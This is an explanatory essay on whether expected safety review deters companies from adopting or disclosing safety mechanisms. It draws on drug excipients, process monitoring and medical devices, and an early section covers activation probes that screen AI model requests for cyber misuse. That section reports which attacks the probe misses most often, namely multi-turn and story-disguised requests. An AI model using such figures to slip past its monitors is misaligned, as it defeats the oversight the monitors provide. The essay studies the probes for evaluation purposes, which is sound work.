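# Does anticipated safety review discourage developers from adopting or disclosing safety features?

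## The choice a developer faces before review

In a safety review, a regulator or appointed evaluator examines a product, or documents about it, and can delay, restrict, penalise or refuse it. The strictest form is approval regulation, under which a company may not sell a product until the regulator accepts experimental evidence that it is safe. The US Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs and medical devices this way, and the Federal Aviation Administration does the same for types of aircraft. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes approval regulation for the most capable AI models. Other regimes require only that the developer submit or publish a document, called a filing, and they punish false or missing statements.

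Review is meant to make products safer, but it can also work against that aim. A safety mechanism is any part, method or procedure that a company adds to make harm less likely or less severe. When the mechanism is novel, the reviewer has no precedent to follow, and the company may not know what evidence the reviewer will want, how long the review will take or how it will end. This is regulatory uncertainty, which differs from strictness because a strict reviewer can still be predictable. A company facing this uncertainty may decide that the mechanism is not worth the trouble, or may decide not to tell the reviewer about it. The same concern applies to drugs, medical devices, nuclear reactors and aircraft, and now to AI.

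### A monitor and a deadline

Suppose an AI developer has built a monitor that checks a model's internal activity for signs of misuse. A language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each word or word fragment it processes. Engineers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to turn these numbers into a score. When the score passes a threshold, the developer can block the request or send it for a more careful check. Running the probe takes little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations.

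Google DeepMind has put such monitors into user-facing versions of its Gemini model. It drew on *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), in which its researchers tested probes for cyber-attack requests. The probe they selected cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model doing the same job. It missed 8.6% of short attack requests, 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation, and 42% of attacks that another model had disguised inside a story. It raised a false alarm on 0.7% of ordinary short requests and on 6.7% of legitimate security questions that resemble attacks.

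A full language model did worse on some of these tests, but the figures are still hard to present to an evaluator who has never assessed a probe, because nobody has settled which miss rate matters most or how low it should be. The Google team counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a missed attack when setting the threshold, because real attacks are very rare. An evaluator might accept that ratio or want something close to the reverse.

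With a filing due, the developer has three options. It can use the monitor and claim it, which means relying on it in the filing so that the reviewer must judge it (nuclear engineers call such a feature "credited"). It can use the monitor without claiming it, either by saying nothing or by mentioning "monitoring" too vaguely to invite questions; this is non-disclosure. Or it can leave the monitor out of the product, which is avoidance if the expected review is the reason. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it out. This makes monitors that read only text less dependable, and makes the need for monitors that read activations, such as this one, more urgent.

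### A decision rule

A simple rule compares what each option is worth to the company:

- Use and claim: B + V − mc − rR
- Use without claiming: B − qP
- Leave out: 0

B is the company's benefit from having the monitor in the product, through fewer incidents, less liability and fewer abusive customers, minus the cost of building and running it. V is the extra value if the reviewer credits the monitor, for instance by letting the company sell more widely or drop a more expensive safeguard. If the company claims the monitor, it expects a delay of m months, at a cost of c per month. There is also a probability r that the reviewer refuses the monitor or demands a redesign, which costs the company R, including any part of B it then loses. If the company uses the monitor without claiming it, q is the probability that someone finds out and P is the penalty. If no rule requires the company to mention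 the monitor, P is close to zero.

B appears in both of the options that use the monitor, so it cancels when the company compares them. The company claims the monitor if V + qP is greater than mc + rR, and otherwise uses it without mentioning it. The monitor's effectiveness affects that comparison only in that a better monitor may lower the chance of refusal or earn more credit, so a company can leave even an excellent one out of its filing. B does affect whether the company uses the monitor at all, because leaving it out is the best choice only when both ways of using it have negative value. Where silent use carries no penalty, review alone therefore gives a company no reason to drop a mechanism that benefits it. Review can lead a company to avoid such a mechanism only if silent use carries a real expected penalty, qP, or if the company has to disclose everything in the product.

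The numbers below are invented and are in millions of dollars. In every row, V is 4, c is 2, R is 10 and P is 20.

| Invented case | B | m | r | q | Claim | Use silently | Leave out | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer knows such monitors | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 11 | 6 | 0 | Claim |
| Reviewer has never seen one | 10 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2 | 6 | 0 | Use silently |
| Reviewer has never seen one, monitor is weaker, omission likely to come out | 7 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −1 | −5 | 0 | Leave out |

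For example, when the reviewer has never seen such a monitor, claiming it yields 10 + 4 − (4 months × 2 per month) − (0.4 × 10) = 2. Using it silently yields 10 − (0.2 × 20) = 6.

The last case changes both B and the chance of discovery. If B stays at 10, as for the strong monitor, and only the chance of discovery rises, to 0.6, silent use is worth −2 and claiming is still worth 2, so the company files. It drops only the weaker monitor. Tougher policing of omissions therefore leads companies to disclose strong mechanisms and remove marginal ones, but an outsider who counted filings would see only improvement. A mechanism that the company judges marginal may also be worth a great deal to the public, since a monitor can protect strangers from a cyber-attack and still have a small B.

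### Waiting for a rival to go first

The rule uses averages, which leave out part of the effect of uncertainty. For example, when the monitor is strong and the chance of discovery is high, claiming is worth 2 and is the company's best option. The four-month delay and 40% chance of refusal behind that figure might be averages of two different reviews that the company thinks equally likely. Claiming is worth 8 in an easy review, with a two-month delay and a 20% chance of refusal, and −4 in a hard one, with a six-month delay and a 60% chance of refusal.

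If a rival with a similar monitor is about to file, the company can leave its own monitor out for one cycle, watch the rival's review, and claim the monitor next time only if the review proves easy. That plan is worth half of 8, or 4, and still 3.6 if the company discounts the delay by 10%, while filing now is worth 2. If the company had already known that review meant four months and a 40% chance of refusal, watching would have taught it nothing, and waiting would have been worth 1.8, less than filing now. The average delay is the same in both situations, so the uncertainty alone makes the company hold the monitor back.

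Chamley and Gale (1994), in *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment*, worked out what happens when everyone reasons like this. In their model, one company's investment has no direct effect on another's profit, but it reveals what the investor knows, so each company has a reason to wait and watch the others. According to Ohio State University lecture notes on the paper, each company with a project that is profitable on average invests with the probability that makes investing and waiting equally attractive, unless the case for investing at once is overwhelming. With the invented numbers above and two developers, that probability is one in nine per cycle, and the first filing arrives on average in about the fifth cycle. The delay cancels the whole gain from learning, so neither developer ends up better off than if it could not see the other. In a large industry,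 almost no company invests for a while, and then investment either surges or collapses.

In that model, players learn from a rival's decision to act, whereas developers facing review would learn mostly from how the rival fared. *Who goes first?* (Wagner, 2018) studies a closer case, in which companies delay so they can learn about an uncertain return from others' experience. How much they could learn depends on what they are unsure of. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745* uses the economist Ariel Stern's distinction between uncertainty about the technology, including how the regulator will understand it, and uncertainty about what the application must contain. Every later applicant can learn from a rival's filing what an application must contain, but can learn much less about how its own technology will fare unless the two monitors are alike.

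Even without uncertainty, a developer may have a reason to go second, because the first company may spend longer in approval. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that pioneers in medical devices spent 34% (7.2 months) longer in approval than the companies that followed them. This delay raises m for whoever files first.

The advantage of being early weighs against these reasons to wait. Mason and Weeds (2003) showed that when the first investor gains an edge, the value of waiting shrinks and may vanish, and that in some conditions rivalry speeds up investment. A developer that files first might shape the test that later monitors have to pass, or win customers who want a reviewed product. In many markets, though, it is doubtful that a safety mechanism brings a large enough advantage to outweigh the value of waiting, since buyers usually pay for what a product does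 and may never notice the monitor.

### The argument that silence gives a company away

Economists have a well-known reason to expect good companies to disclose anyway. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the argument in 1981, and *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews later research on it. Imagine four developers whose monitors catch 90%, 70%, 50% and 30% of attacks. Customers know the four figures but not which developer has which. If no developer publishes its result, customers assume each catches the average, 60%. The developer at 90% therefore gains by publishing. The average of the remaining three is then 50%, so the developer at 70% publishes too. That lowers the average to 40%, so the developer at 50% also publishes, and customers can infer that the last one catches only 30%. Economists call this process unravelling, and if it worked reliably,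 no law would need to require disclosure.

Unravelling adds a penalty for silence to the developer's decision rule, and the penalty applies even if nobody finds out what the company withheld. A company that quietly uses a monitor looks the same from outside as a company that has none, so both would face the same suspicion, which would penalize non-disclosure as well as avoidance.

The argument needs strong assumptions, and Dranove and Jin list eight. Quality must lie on a single, well-defined scale. Sellers must know their own quality fully, and nobody else may know it. Disclosure must cost nothing, and competing sellers must not act strategically towards one another. Buyers must be alike, be willing to pay for any improvement, draw the right conclusion from a seller's silence, and know the range of quality on the market. They also report evidence that unravelling often does not happen in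 practice.

A novel monitor under review breaks several of these assumptions. Disclosure costs mc + rR. Dranove and Jin cite earlier work showing that when disclosure is costly, only sellers above some quality threshold disclose. If every company faced the same cost, the silent ones would still be the weaker ones. But reviewers' unfamiliarity with novel mechanisms raises the cost of disclosing them, so the silent companies may include some of the best.

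Monitors also can't be ranked on a single scale. Kramár and colleagues found that no method did best across all their tests. For example, a probe that caught more disguised attacks might raise more false alarms on long documents. Some developers may not know how good their monitor is. *Certification Design with Common Values* cites a 1985 result by Ronald Dye that if some sellers don't know their own quality, those with bad results can stay silent and pass as uninformed.

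When the mechanism is new, the weakest assumption seems to be that buyers know the range of quality. Customers and reviewers treat silence as bad news only if they expected disclosure, and a reader who has never heard of activation probes will not notice that a filing omits them. Dranove and Jin give two more reasons for silence that apply here. The certification standard may be unclear, and a seller with a good result today may fear having to keep publishing when later results are worse. A monitor's catch rate, for example, could well fall as attackers adapt to it.

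Companies also have reasons unrelated to review for not disclosing safety features. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists interests that people commonly weigh against transparency, including trade secrets and security, since disclosure may reveal vulnerabilities. A detailed description of a monitor could help an attacker evade it or a competitor copy it.

Competitors can learn from a disclosure even if it contains no technical detail. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that has verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability and must decide whether to warn the public. The warning lets defenders patch their systems, but it also suggests to a rival that the laboratory is ahead, and the rival may speed up its own research. Let b be the laboratory's return from warning, x the probability that a warning sets off the rival, and K the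 laboratory's loss if that happens. The laboratory warns when the cost of preparing the report is below b − Kx. K is larger for an advanced laboratory because it has more of a lead to lose, so whenever x is above zero, advanced laboratories warn less often than others, which reverses the usual unravelling result.

Ding starts from Anthropic's disclosure in April 2026 that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software. Ding concedes that public records cannot establish whether the announcement changed the release schedule of Anthropic's competitor OpenAI. Ding's model also concerns warnings about danger, and it applies to safety mechanisms only to the extent that describing a safeguard reveals how capable the underlying AI model is. It does show that an observer cannot tell from a silent filing alone whether the company feared its reviewer or its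 rivals.

### What could count as evidence

The same difficulty arises when a mechanism is missing altogether. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes engineering problems that keep probes from being widely adopted. Accuracy is hard to achieve because legitimate security work is difficult to distinguish from an attack, and reading every fragment of text is practical only if engineers build the probe into the software that runs the model. The absence of a probe is therefore weak evidence that a company left it out to avoid trouble in review. To establish that, a researcher has to show that the company could have used the mechanism, expected it to cause trouble in review, and left it out for that reason. Four kinds of evidence bear on this.

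Surveys are the most direct evidence. They can reveal a safety mechanism that a developer planned but never built, and which therefore appears in no public record. But respondents usually want lighter review and know which answers help their case. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* observes that, until recently, the claim that delay under the EU's Medical Device Regulation reduces innovation rested largely on self-report. It credits two 2026 contributions with changing this, an economic model of companies' incentives and a survey of manufacturers, though the survey is also self-report.

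Approval times come from regulators' records and measure m without relying on anyone's opinion. Their main weakness is that they cover only products that companies filed, so if companies drop the mechanisms they expect to fare worst, the records will understate the delay those mechanisms would have met. A long review does not prove deterrence, since the pioneers in Stern's data filed despite it. Stern also found that approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was, so a slow review is weak evidence that the reviewer struggled with something new.

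Changes in the rules come closest to an experiment. Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, compared types of medical device that the Food and Drug Administration had deregulated with types that it had not. Deregulation led to more and better new technologies, and the gains were largest among smaller companies with less experience of regulation. Unlike surveys, this comparison shows what companies did. But regulators choose which products to deregulate, in this case certain established types, and those may differ from the rest in ways that affect innovation. Timing is also a problem, because innovation does not always respond to a new rule immediately or directly, as *Impact of Regulatory Changes on Innovations in the Medical Device Industry* points out. And because deregulation reduces both the cost and the unpredictability of review, it is hard to tell which of the two had been holding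 companies back.

Internal documents can show motive. An email in which an engineer proposes a monitor and a manager replies that the regulator would never accept it would settle a particular case better than any statistic. Such documents reach the public mostly through lawsuits, investigations and leaks, so companies in trouble are overrepresented. Companies also have reason not to write them. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote legal guidance warning businesses that an engineer's email about a possible design flaw may later implicate the company in court. They argue that without a duty to document dangers, developers will tend to suppress such records. Voluntary publications can mislead in the other direction, because companies can choose material that reflects well on them. If an archive contains no evidence of avoidance, there may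 have been none, or people may have agreed to it in a meeting and taken no notes.

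## Drug makers: new ingredients and new ways of monitoring production

Medicines contain inactive ingredients, called excipients, that hold a tablet together, keep the drug stable or control how the body absorbs it. Excipients can make up 90% of a medicine. The FDA reviews a new excipient only when a company includes it in an application to test or sell a particular drug, and it reviews new production methods the same way.

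This approach has a scientific basis, because an ingredient that is harmless in a tablet may be dangerous in an injection, and a machine that mixes one powder evenly may fail with another. The FDA also has limited legal authority to review a technology apart from a product. But this means one product has to bear the risk of a technology that many products could use.

An expert committee advising the FDA examined this problem in the National Academies' *Innovations in Pharmaceutical Manufacturing on the Horizon* (2021). Agency staff may know a new method and support it, but a manufacturer learns whether the FDA will accept it only after a product made with it has gone through the whole review. If reviewers ask for unexpected studies, those studies add to that product's costs, and the delay may make it unprofitable. Later companies benefit from the precedent without having paid to set it, although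 the committee noted that a method needs further approvals before it spreads widely.

This can block a useful technology. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a new excipient would be worth $5 million to each of 20 medicines, and that its first review would cost $30 million in studies and delay. The excipient would be worth $100 million in all, but the $5 million gain to any one medicine wouldn't justify the first review. That review costs so much because any delay holds up the whole drug. In the decision rule set out earlier, the monthly cost of delay, c, is therefore the income from the entire medicine, while the benefit, B, is only what the new ingredient adds to it.

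Choosing which drug should go first is also hard. The maker of an innovative drug could afford the extra work, but has the most to lose from a delay. The maker of an established generic drug risks less, but the committee doubted that the drug would earn enough to cover the cost of that work.

A drug application must list every ingredient, so a company must either submit a new excipient to review or do without it. Under the decision rule described earlier, compulsory disclosure is one of the conditions in which review can cause avoidance.

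### What formulators told the US Pharmacopeia

The US Pharmacopeia (USP), a nonprofit organisation that sets quality standards for medicines, launched an online survey in March 2019 to learn how the approval route affects new excipients. Its staff published the results in *USP Novel Excipients Survey* (Pharmaceutical Technology, 2020). In the previous five years, all 264 respondents had formulated medicines or supervised people who did. Drug manufacturers employed 49% of them, excipient manufacturers 22% and excipient distributors 6%, and most of the others worked for contract firms or universities. About 59% worked at companies with more than 500 employees, and 58% were in the United States, 18% in Europe and 13% in India. Most were scientists, formulators or quality staff, and only 6% were regulatory affairs managers, so many respondents probably knew the FDA's demands mainly through colleagues.

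| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Existing excipients had limited drug development | 84% |
| Had difficulty using novel excipients in drugs for the US market | 77% |
| Had reformulated a drug because they were limited to excipients in approved drugs | 40% |
| Had dropped a drug because of the limits of existing excipients | 28% |
| Expected to use novel excipients in the next five years if US rules stayed the same | 55% |
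| Did not expect to use them | 29% |
| Did not expect to use them, among those at companies with more than 500 employees | 43% |

Among respondents who had reformulated a drug, 64% reported a delay of one to five years. One respondent wrote that their company considered approval too difficult if an excipient was missing from the FDA's database of ingredients in approved drugs, or if the company wanted to use it at a higher level or by another route. In those cases, "the second best formulation has been pursued or the project stopped." Another reported that a company had refused to proceed with a formulation containing two novel excipients. USP selected these comments, so they show that companies have avoided such excipients but not how often.

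The percentages are weaker evidence that review was the cause, because the 77% who had difficulty were not all describing difficulty with the FDA. Regulatory issues were the most common challenge named in using novel excipients, but only 25% named them, compared with 12% for safety. The two categories overlap, since a company may need more toxicology data because a reviewer will ask for it.

Companies also dropped drugs for technical reasons. Of the respondents who had dropped a drug, 52% could not make a stable product with the excipients in approved drugs, 52% could not get the drug to dissolve or be absorbed well enough, and 48% could not deliver an effective dose. These answers are compatible with deterrence, because a novel excipient might have solved the problem and the company may have been unwilling to try one. But they do not show that a suitable excipient existed, or that the company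 would have used it if review had been easier.

Excipient makers had a commercial interest in the answers, since an easier route to approval would help them sell new products. Half of the respondents from excipient makers and distributors reported dropped drugs, compared with 22% of those from drug manufacturers and their contractors. Drug makers decide whether to drop a drug, so 22% is probably a better guide than the overall 28%. The two groups differed less on whether existing excipients had limited development, with 92% and 82% saying they had.

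The figure for large companies is uncertain because Pharmaceutical Technology reports it in two incompatible ways. It says in one place that 43% of respondents at large companies did not expect to use novel excipients, and in another that large companies accounted for 43% of everyone who did not expect to use them. On the first reading, reluctance was about 43% at large companies and 9% at small ones. On the second, it was about 21% and 40%, which would make small companies the more reluctant. The first reading fits better with the finding that 84% of respondents at large companies had difficulty with novel excipients, compared with 67% at smaller ones. USP put the survey's margin of error at six percentage points, but that covers only chance variation in who answered, and people with a grievance may have been more willing to take part.

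More than half of the survey's respondents expected to use novel excipients under the existing rules, and 44% had used excipients from drugs approved only outside the United States while developing drugs for the US market. Even taken at face value, then, the survey does not show a general refusal to innovate.

Most excipients are also not safety mechanisms in the sense used here. Many improve absorption or shelf life, which makes a drug work better without making it less likely to cause harm. The clearest exceptions are excipients that make opioid painkillers harder to abuse, for instance by making a tablet difficult to crush or turning it into a gel when someone tries to dissolve and inject it. Supporters of separate review gave abuse-deterrent opioids as a main example of the public benefit. USP did not ask about abuse deterrents separately, so its results cannot show whether companies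 left them out. A new excipient can itself be toxic, so the FDA has good reason to examine it closely.

### The FDA's attempt at separate review

Formulators had asked the FDA for a way to have an excipient reviewed by itself, and in 2019 the agency proposed a pilot programme to do this. USP (2020) supported the proposal in a letter that cited its survey and offered its standard-setting work to help the programme. The survey's sponsor therefore had a stake in the reform.

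The FDA launched the pilot in 2021 as the Pilot Program for the Review of Innovation and Modernization of Excipients, or PRIME. The maker of a novel excipient could submit safety and quality data, and the agency would assess them before any drug company used the ingredient in an application. This would have moved much of the first-applicant cost from a drug company with one product at stake to an excipient maker that could recover it from many customers. Some of the cost would have remained, because when the FDA proposed the programme, it expected to add a reviewed excipient to its database only after an approved drug had used it. The first drug company to use the excipient would still have had to choose an ingredient missing from the database that formulators consult.

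Van Arnum reported in *What's Trending in Excipients* in 2026 that the FDA had cancelled the PRIME pilot for unknown reasons. The same article describes the programme as "deprioritized" and stalled, so the agency may not have formally ended it. The article names no excipient that completed the review. PRIME could have been a useful test of deterrence. If drug companies had begun using novel excipients soon after the FDA cleared them separately, that would have been good evidence that the old route had been holding them back.

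The excipient industry's trade association is writing a guide to help companies decide what data a new excipient needs. It presented draft decision trees in May 2026 and hopes to have a full draft by the end of the year. Dave Schoneker, who chairs one of its committees, told Van Arnum that the aim was to reduce the risk of bringing forward novel excipients, then corrected himself to say the perceived risk. He thinks only entirely new chemicals pose a significant unknown danger, and that companies could often justify modified or blended excipients with existing safety data. If he is right, companies avoid novel excipients partly because they overestimate what reviewers would require.

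### "Don't use" or "don't tell"

Unlike ingredients, some production methods can be used by a company without relying on them in a filing. Drug factories have traditionally worked in batches. Workers blend a powder for a fixed time, send samples to a laboratory and release the batch if the samples pass. Process analytical technology, or PAT, adds measurements during production. For example, a sensor in the blender can track how evenly the drug has mixed, so the operator knows when to stop. This can protect patients, because a badly mixed batch contains some tablets with too much drug and others with too little, and a small sample may miss them.

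It can also be much faster. At a workshop summarised in the National Academies' *Barriers to Innovations in Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2020), Mauricio Futran of Johnson & Johnson said that laboratory testing of tablets needed seven instruments and took from days to a month. He said one instrument on a continuous production line could supply all the necessary information in minutes or hours.

When the FDA began promoting PAT in the early 2000s, people discussing the industry's response coined the phrase "don't use" or "don't tell". "Don't use" refers to avoidance, in which a company keeps the old method because it expects trouble with the new one. "Don't tell" refers to non-disclosure, in which a company installs a sensor and its engineers learn from the readings, but the company mentions only the approved laboratory tests in its filings and still relies on those tests to release batches.

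It is uncertain who first used the phrase. The FDA's Science Board held one of the early public discussions of PAT on 16 November 2001. The speakers listed in the FDA's *Process Analytical Technology (PAT) Initiative* include Norman Winskill and Steve Hammond of Pfizer, who gave an industry view of the new tools. Ajaz Hussain, a senior FDA official, also spoke. One of his slides, in the FDA's *Emerging Science Issues in Pharmaceutical Manufacturing*, covered the regulatory risks and uncertainties of improving a process.

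The FDA accepted that "don't use" was at least partly true. In a July 2002 newsletter, it wrote that the industry tended to stay with established technology partly because it saw a risk of regulatory uncertainty. *PAT — A Framework for Innovative Pharmaceutical Development, Manufacturing, and Quality Assurance* (FDA, 2004) called regulatory uncertainty a reason "often cited" for companies' hesitancy, and traced that uncertainty to a perception that the system was rigid. It also mentioned scientific and technical reasons. These statements carry some weight because the FDA had no obvious interest in blaming itself, but the agency was mostly repeating what companies had told it.

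"Don't tell" is harder to document, because a company is unlikely to reveal publicly that it hid a sensor from its regulator. The review *Trends in process analytical technology* lists companies' reluctance to disclose their process monitoring as one of the field's gaps. This reluctance is consistent with "don't tell", but companies may instead be keeping their methods from competitors while describing them fully to the FDA.

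There is, however, a clear reason a company might not want to know or report more about its production. *Innovation and Continuous Improvement in Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2004), by FDA staff working on the PAT initiative, criticised pass-or-fail limits, such as a rule that no unit in a sample may fall outside 75% to 125% of a target. Under such a rule, a company that tests more tablets is more likely to fail. Suppose one tablet in 1,000 is outside the limits. A test of 10 tablets will find a bad one about 1% of the time, while a sensor that measures 1,000 tablets from the same batch will find at least one about 63% of the time. A failure sets off an investigation that takes a lot of staff time and, according to the report, seldom finds a permanent solution.

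This problem comes from applying a rule designed for small samples to an instrument that measures nearly everything. Clearer guidance about that rule would not solve it, even if the company could then predict exactly how the reviewer would respond. Emil Ciurczak, a consultant on one of the main sensor technologies, described a similar motive in GEN's *Experts Now View Process Analytic Technology as a Critical Component of Quality-by-Design* (2011). Ciurczak thought companies were "afraid of seeing what they're going to see" and preferred to hope no problem would appear. Ciurczak also said manufacturers were wary of having to document new technology to regulators, as they had been in the 1970s with a laboratory technique that is now standard.

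The most concrete case of a company giving up a monitoring method comes from Pfizer. Roger Nosal, who led its work on manufacturing and quality filings, told the 2020 workshop that Pfizer had abandoned real-time release testing, in which measurements during production replace laboratory tests on the finished product. Pfizer already had approval to use it for seven products. But the sensors and the models that interpreted their readings needed regular adjustment, and changes to a probe's sensitivity or a model's algorithm required new regulatory submissions. These requirements and the maintenance costs left Pfizer without a business case for the method.

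Nosal was speaking for a company that wanted lighter rules, and Pfizer's internal calculations are not public. Still, the example is stronger evidence than a survey answer about what companies might do, because it concerns something the company did. It also shows that the first review may not be the main obstacle. Pfizer had passed that review seven times and knew what regulators wanted. Repeated review of small changes defeated the method, and this is a particular problem for any monitor that engineers must keep tuning for it to work well.

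### What the FDA changed, and how far adoption has come

In its 2004 guidance, the FDA tried to remove the fear of what it called "regulatory impasse". PAT would be voluntary, and a company that used it for one product would not have to use it for others. The FDA created a team of reviewers, factory investigators and compliance officers, and trained and certified them together so that they would apply the same standards to filings and plant inspections. The framework also let companies collect research data during production, which made it easier to try out a sensor before relying on it. By the time the working groups reported in 2004, the new team had completed one inspection and one visit to a plant that had not yet opened.

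Seven years later, GEN found adoption had barely begun. Some companies used PAT while developing a process but not in the factory, and some that had cut production times with it did not use it in later projects. Justin Neway of the software company Aegis Analytical said too little hard data was public to know PAT's effect.

The FDA's drug centre tried again in 2014 with its Emerging Technology Program. A company with a new production method can discuss it with a specialist team before filing an application, and the team is supposed to pass what it learns to the reviewers and inspectors who will handle the application. The National Academies committee reported in 2021 that companies valued these discussions, but that the team's knowledge did not reach the rest of the agency consistently. Companies still expected to educate reviewers and inspectors by answering repeated requests for information.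 The committee described a gap between FDA leaders who encouraged innovation in speeches and the front-line staff who decided on applications. It noted that reviewers also had to meet strict deadlines, so an unfamiliar method put pressure on them as well as on the company.

*Barriers to Innovation in Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (Nosal, Cauchon and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the problems this gap can cause. A company planned to put 75 existing products into a new type of vial, which is a fairly direct safety feature because it breaks less often and does not shed flakes of glass into the medicine. Stability tests on all 75 products would take a long time, so the company proposed to group similar products and test representative ones. The Emerging Technology team largely supported the idea, but when the company filed, the FDA's assessors wanted stability results for every product.

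The case study gives only the industry's side, and the assessors may have had good reasons, since glass can interact differently with different drugs. But the company had followed the FDA's advice and still could not predict how the review would go. The project was delayed and cost more as a result. The company did not abandon the vial, and Nosal and colleagues call the project a qualified success.

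The other four cases also suggest that advanced methods were still far from routine in 2025:

- The developers of a fully robotic line for filling vials and syringes were still working on it. The FDA had met them, while European and Italian regulators declined because the line was not yet tied to a particular drug.
- A company had obtained permission to use a new test for biological drugs in clinical trials in 32 countries. The FDA asked it to keep running the old tests alongside the new one for an extended period, which removed much of the saving.
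- No company had yet included a robot that grows cells in an application for a product.
- Complex computer models for controlling production would take an estimated five to seven years to reach first commercial use.

Five selected cases cannot show how often companies adopt new methods, and public data are still largely lacking, as Neway complained. One of the few counts comes from Christine Moore of Merck, who told the 2020 workshop that the FDA had approved seven applications involving continuous manufacturing, in which material flows through the production steps without stopping. Seven is few for an industry with thousands of products, but it shows that companies do sometimes take a new method through review. The National Academies' *Innovations in Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2020) lists Pfizer among the companies using continuous methods, so although Pfizer gave up real-time release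 testing, it was not avoiding new technology in general.

The FDA has continued to add programmes. At a workshop covered in the National Academies' *Innovations in Pharmaceutical Manufacturing on the Horizon* (2022), Michael Kopcha, who led the agency's work on drug quality, cited more than 60 research projects and a new framework for evaluating advanced manufacturing. Nosal and colleagues report that companies find the FDA the easiest of the major regulators to talk to.

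Much of the evidence for regulatory deterrence comes from a small group of people. Nosal provided the Pfizer example at the 2020 workshop and was first author of the 2025 case studies, and the workshop was one of the 2021 committee's sources. These accounts agree, but they don't independently confirm one another.

### Old plants and thin margins

Drug makers may also have had little to gain from changing how they produce drugs. Before the FDA's 2004 report, people in manufacturing and some regulators told the agency that there was no economic motive to improve, and pointed to the difference between what a drug costs to make and what it sells for. The maker of an expensive patented drug loses little from an inefficient factory but a great deal from an interruption in supply. Generic manufacturers, by contrast, often have margins too small to pay for new equipment.

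Existing plants make this worse. The 2021 committee found that a company usually has good reason to install new technology only when it needs more capacity or its old equipment is wearing out. Even then, it has to move each product to the new process separately, and may need to build up stocks in case something goes wrong. Generic manufacturers often have to move several products at once. At the 2020 workshop, Paul Collins of Eli Lilly expressed the usual objection by asking why anyone would change a process that works. Other explanations involve neither money nor regulators. BioPharm International, for example, attributes the slow spread of PAT to its learning curve.

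The FDA report cites an estimate that more efficient manufacturing could save as much as $90 billion a year worldwide, roughly the cost of developing 80 to 90 new drugs. This seems to contradict the economic explanation, because companies should have pursued savings that large unless something stood in the way. But the FDA staff treated the estimate as uncertain and called for a more rigorous analysis. The total could also consist of many savings that are each too small to justify changing a particular product.

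Thin margins and regulatory review are difficult to separate as explanations because review is itself one of the costs of change. Shanley (2017), in *Breaking Through Obstacles to Improve Drug Manufacturing*, attributes the industry's slow modernisation to the complexity and expense of improving a process after approval and then getting regulators around the world to accept the improvement. A review that costs $2 million is a minor expense for a drug that earns billions, but it may stop a generic manufacturer from changing anything. In that case, both thin margins and review are causes, and removing either might change the decision.

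The FDA's 2004 reforms offer a partial test because they were meant to reduce uncertainty without changing the economics. Adoption did not rise quickly, as it should have if uncertainty about the FDA had been the main obstacle. This favours the economic explanation, but not decisively. Companies may have doubted that front-line reviewers would follow the guidance, and the glass vial case suggests such doubts could be reasonable. The FDA also could not change the rules in other countries, and a company that sells one product worldwide may keep the old method everywhere if one important regulator is likely to object to the new one.

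Companies accept difficult reviews when the benefit is large enough. The 2021 committee gave the example of cancer drugs that join an antibody to a toxic compound. These were very hard to manufacture and analyse, but patients could not have the treatment without the new technology, and companies and regulators worked out how to produce it. The committee expected companies to continue to be quicker to adopt methods that make new products possible than methods that make existing products more reliable.

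Many safety mechanisms are in the second group. Better monitoring may prevent contamination or a shortage, and Kopcha told the 2020 workshop that quality problems cause 62% of drug shortages. But monitoring does not usually give the company a new product to sell, so an unpredictable review is most likely to deter companies from measures that mainly benefit patients. The committee doubted that the FDA could solve the problem for generic drugs, which make up most of the supply, by changing how it reviews technology. It concluded that policy-makers would mainly have to provide the necessary incentives, and it made no new recommendations to the agency on generic manufacturing.

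## Medical devices: the cost of going first, and evidence that scrutiny can produce safer designs

US medical device rules make an unfamiliar design more expensive to review than a close copy of an old one. Economists have used FDA records to measure part of that cost. The same records show that, after a radiation scandal, makers of medical scanners added safety features and claimed them in their filings while review was slowing.

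The FDA has overseen devices since 1976. It sorts them into narrow types, such as daily-wear soft contact lenses, and puts each type in one of three classes. Makers of Class I devices, which carry the least risk, generally only have to register their factories. Most Class II devices need clearance, known as 510(k) after a section of the law. Class III devices, such as coronary stents, generally need full approval, for which the company must supply clinical evidence. Rogers cites average costs of $24 million and a ten-month delay for clearance, and $75 million for full approval. These figures come from a 2010 survey of 204 companies, most of them at an early stage, which estimated their own costs and had an interest in faster review.

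### Clearance by likeness to an older device

To get clearance, a company compares its device with one already on the market, called the predicate, and argues that the two are "substantially equivalent". The FDA decides this in steps:

1. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate.
2. If it also has the same technology, it is equivalent.
3. If the technology differs, the FDA asks whether the difference raises new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness. If so, the device fails.
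4. If not, the company must supply data showing that the device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate.

A new device that the FDA does not find substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market goes into Class III, whatever its risk. The company then needs full approval, unless it persuades the FDA to put the device in a lower class through a procedure called De Novo, which has existed since 1997.

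Suppose the maker of an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a vein, invents a sensor that detects the wrong drug. Without the sensor, the pump resembles older pumps and passes at the second step, but adding the sensor means it has to pass the third step instead. If the FDA decides that a faulty sensor would be a new kind of hazard, the whole pump can no longer use the cheaper route. Based on the survey's averages, that would cost another $51 million, although De Novo might reduce that amount.

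The company also gets no credit for the sensor in this comparison, because a pump only has to match its predicate. If the FDA accepts the new pump, rivals can use it as a predicate for their own. The inventor therefore bears the cost of going first, much like the first drug company to use a new ingredient.

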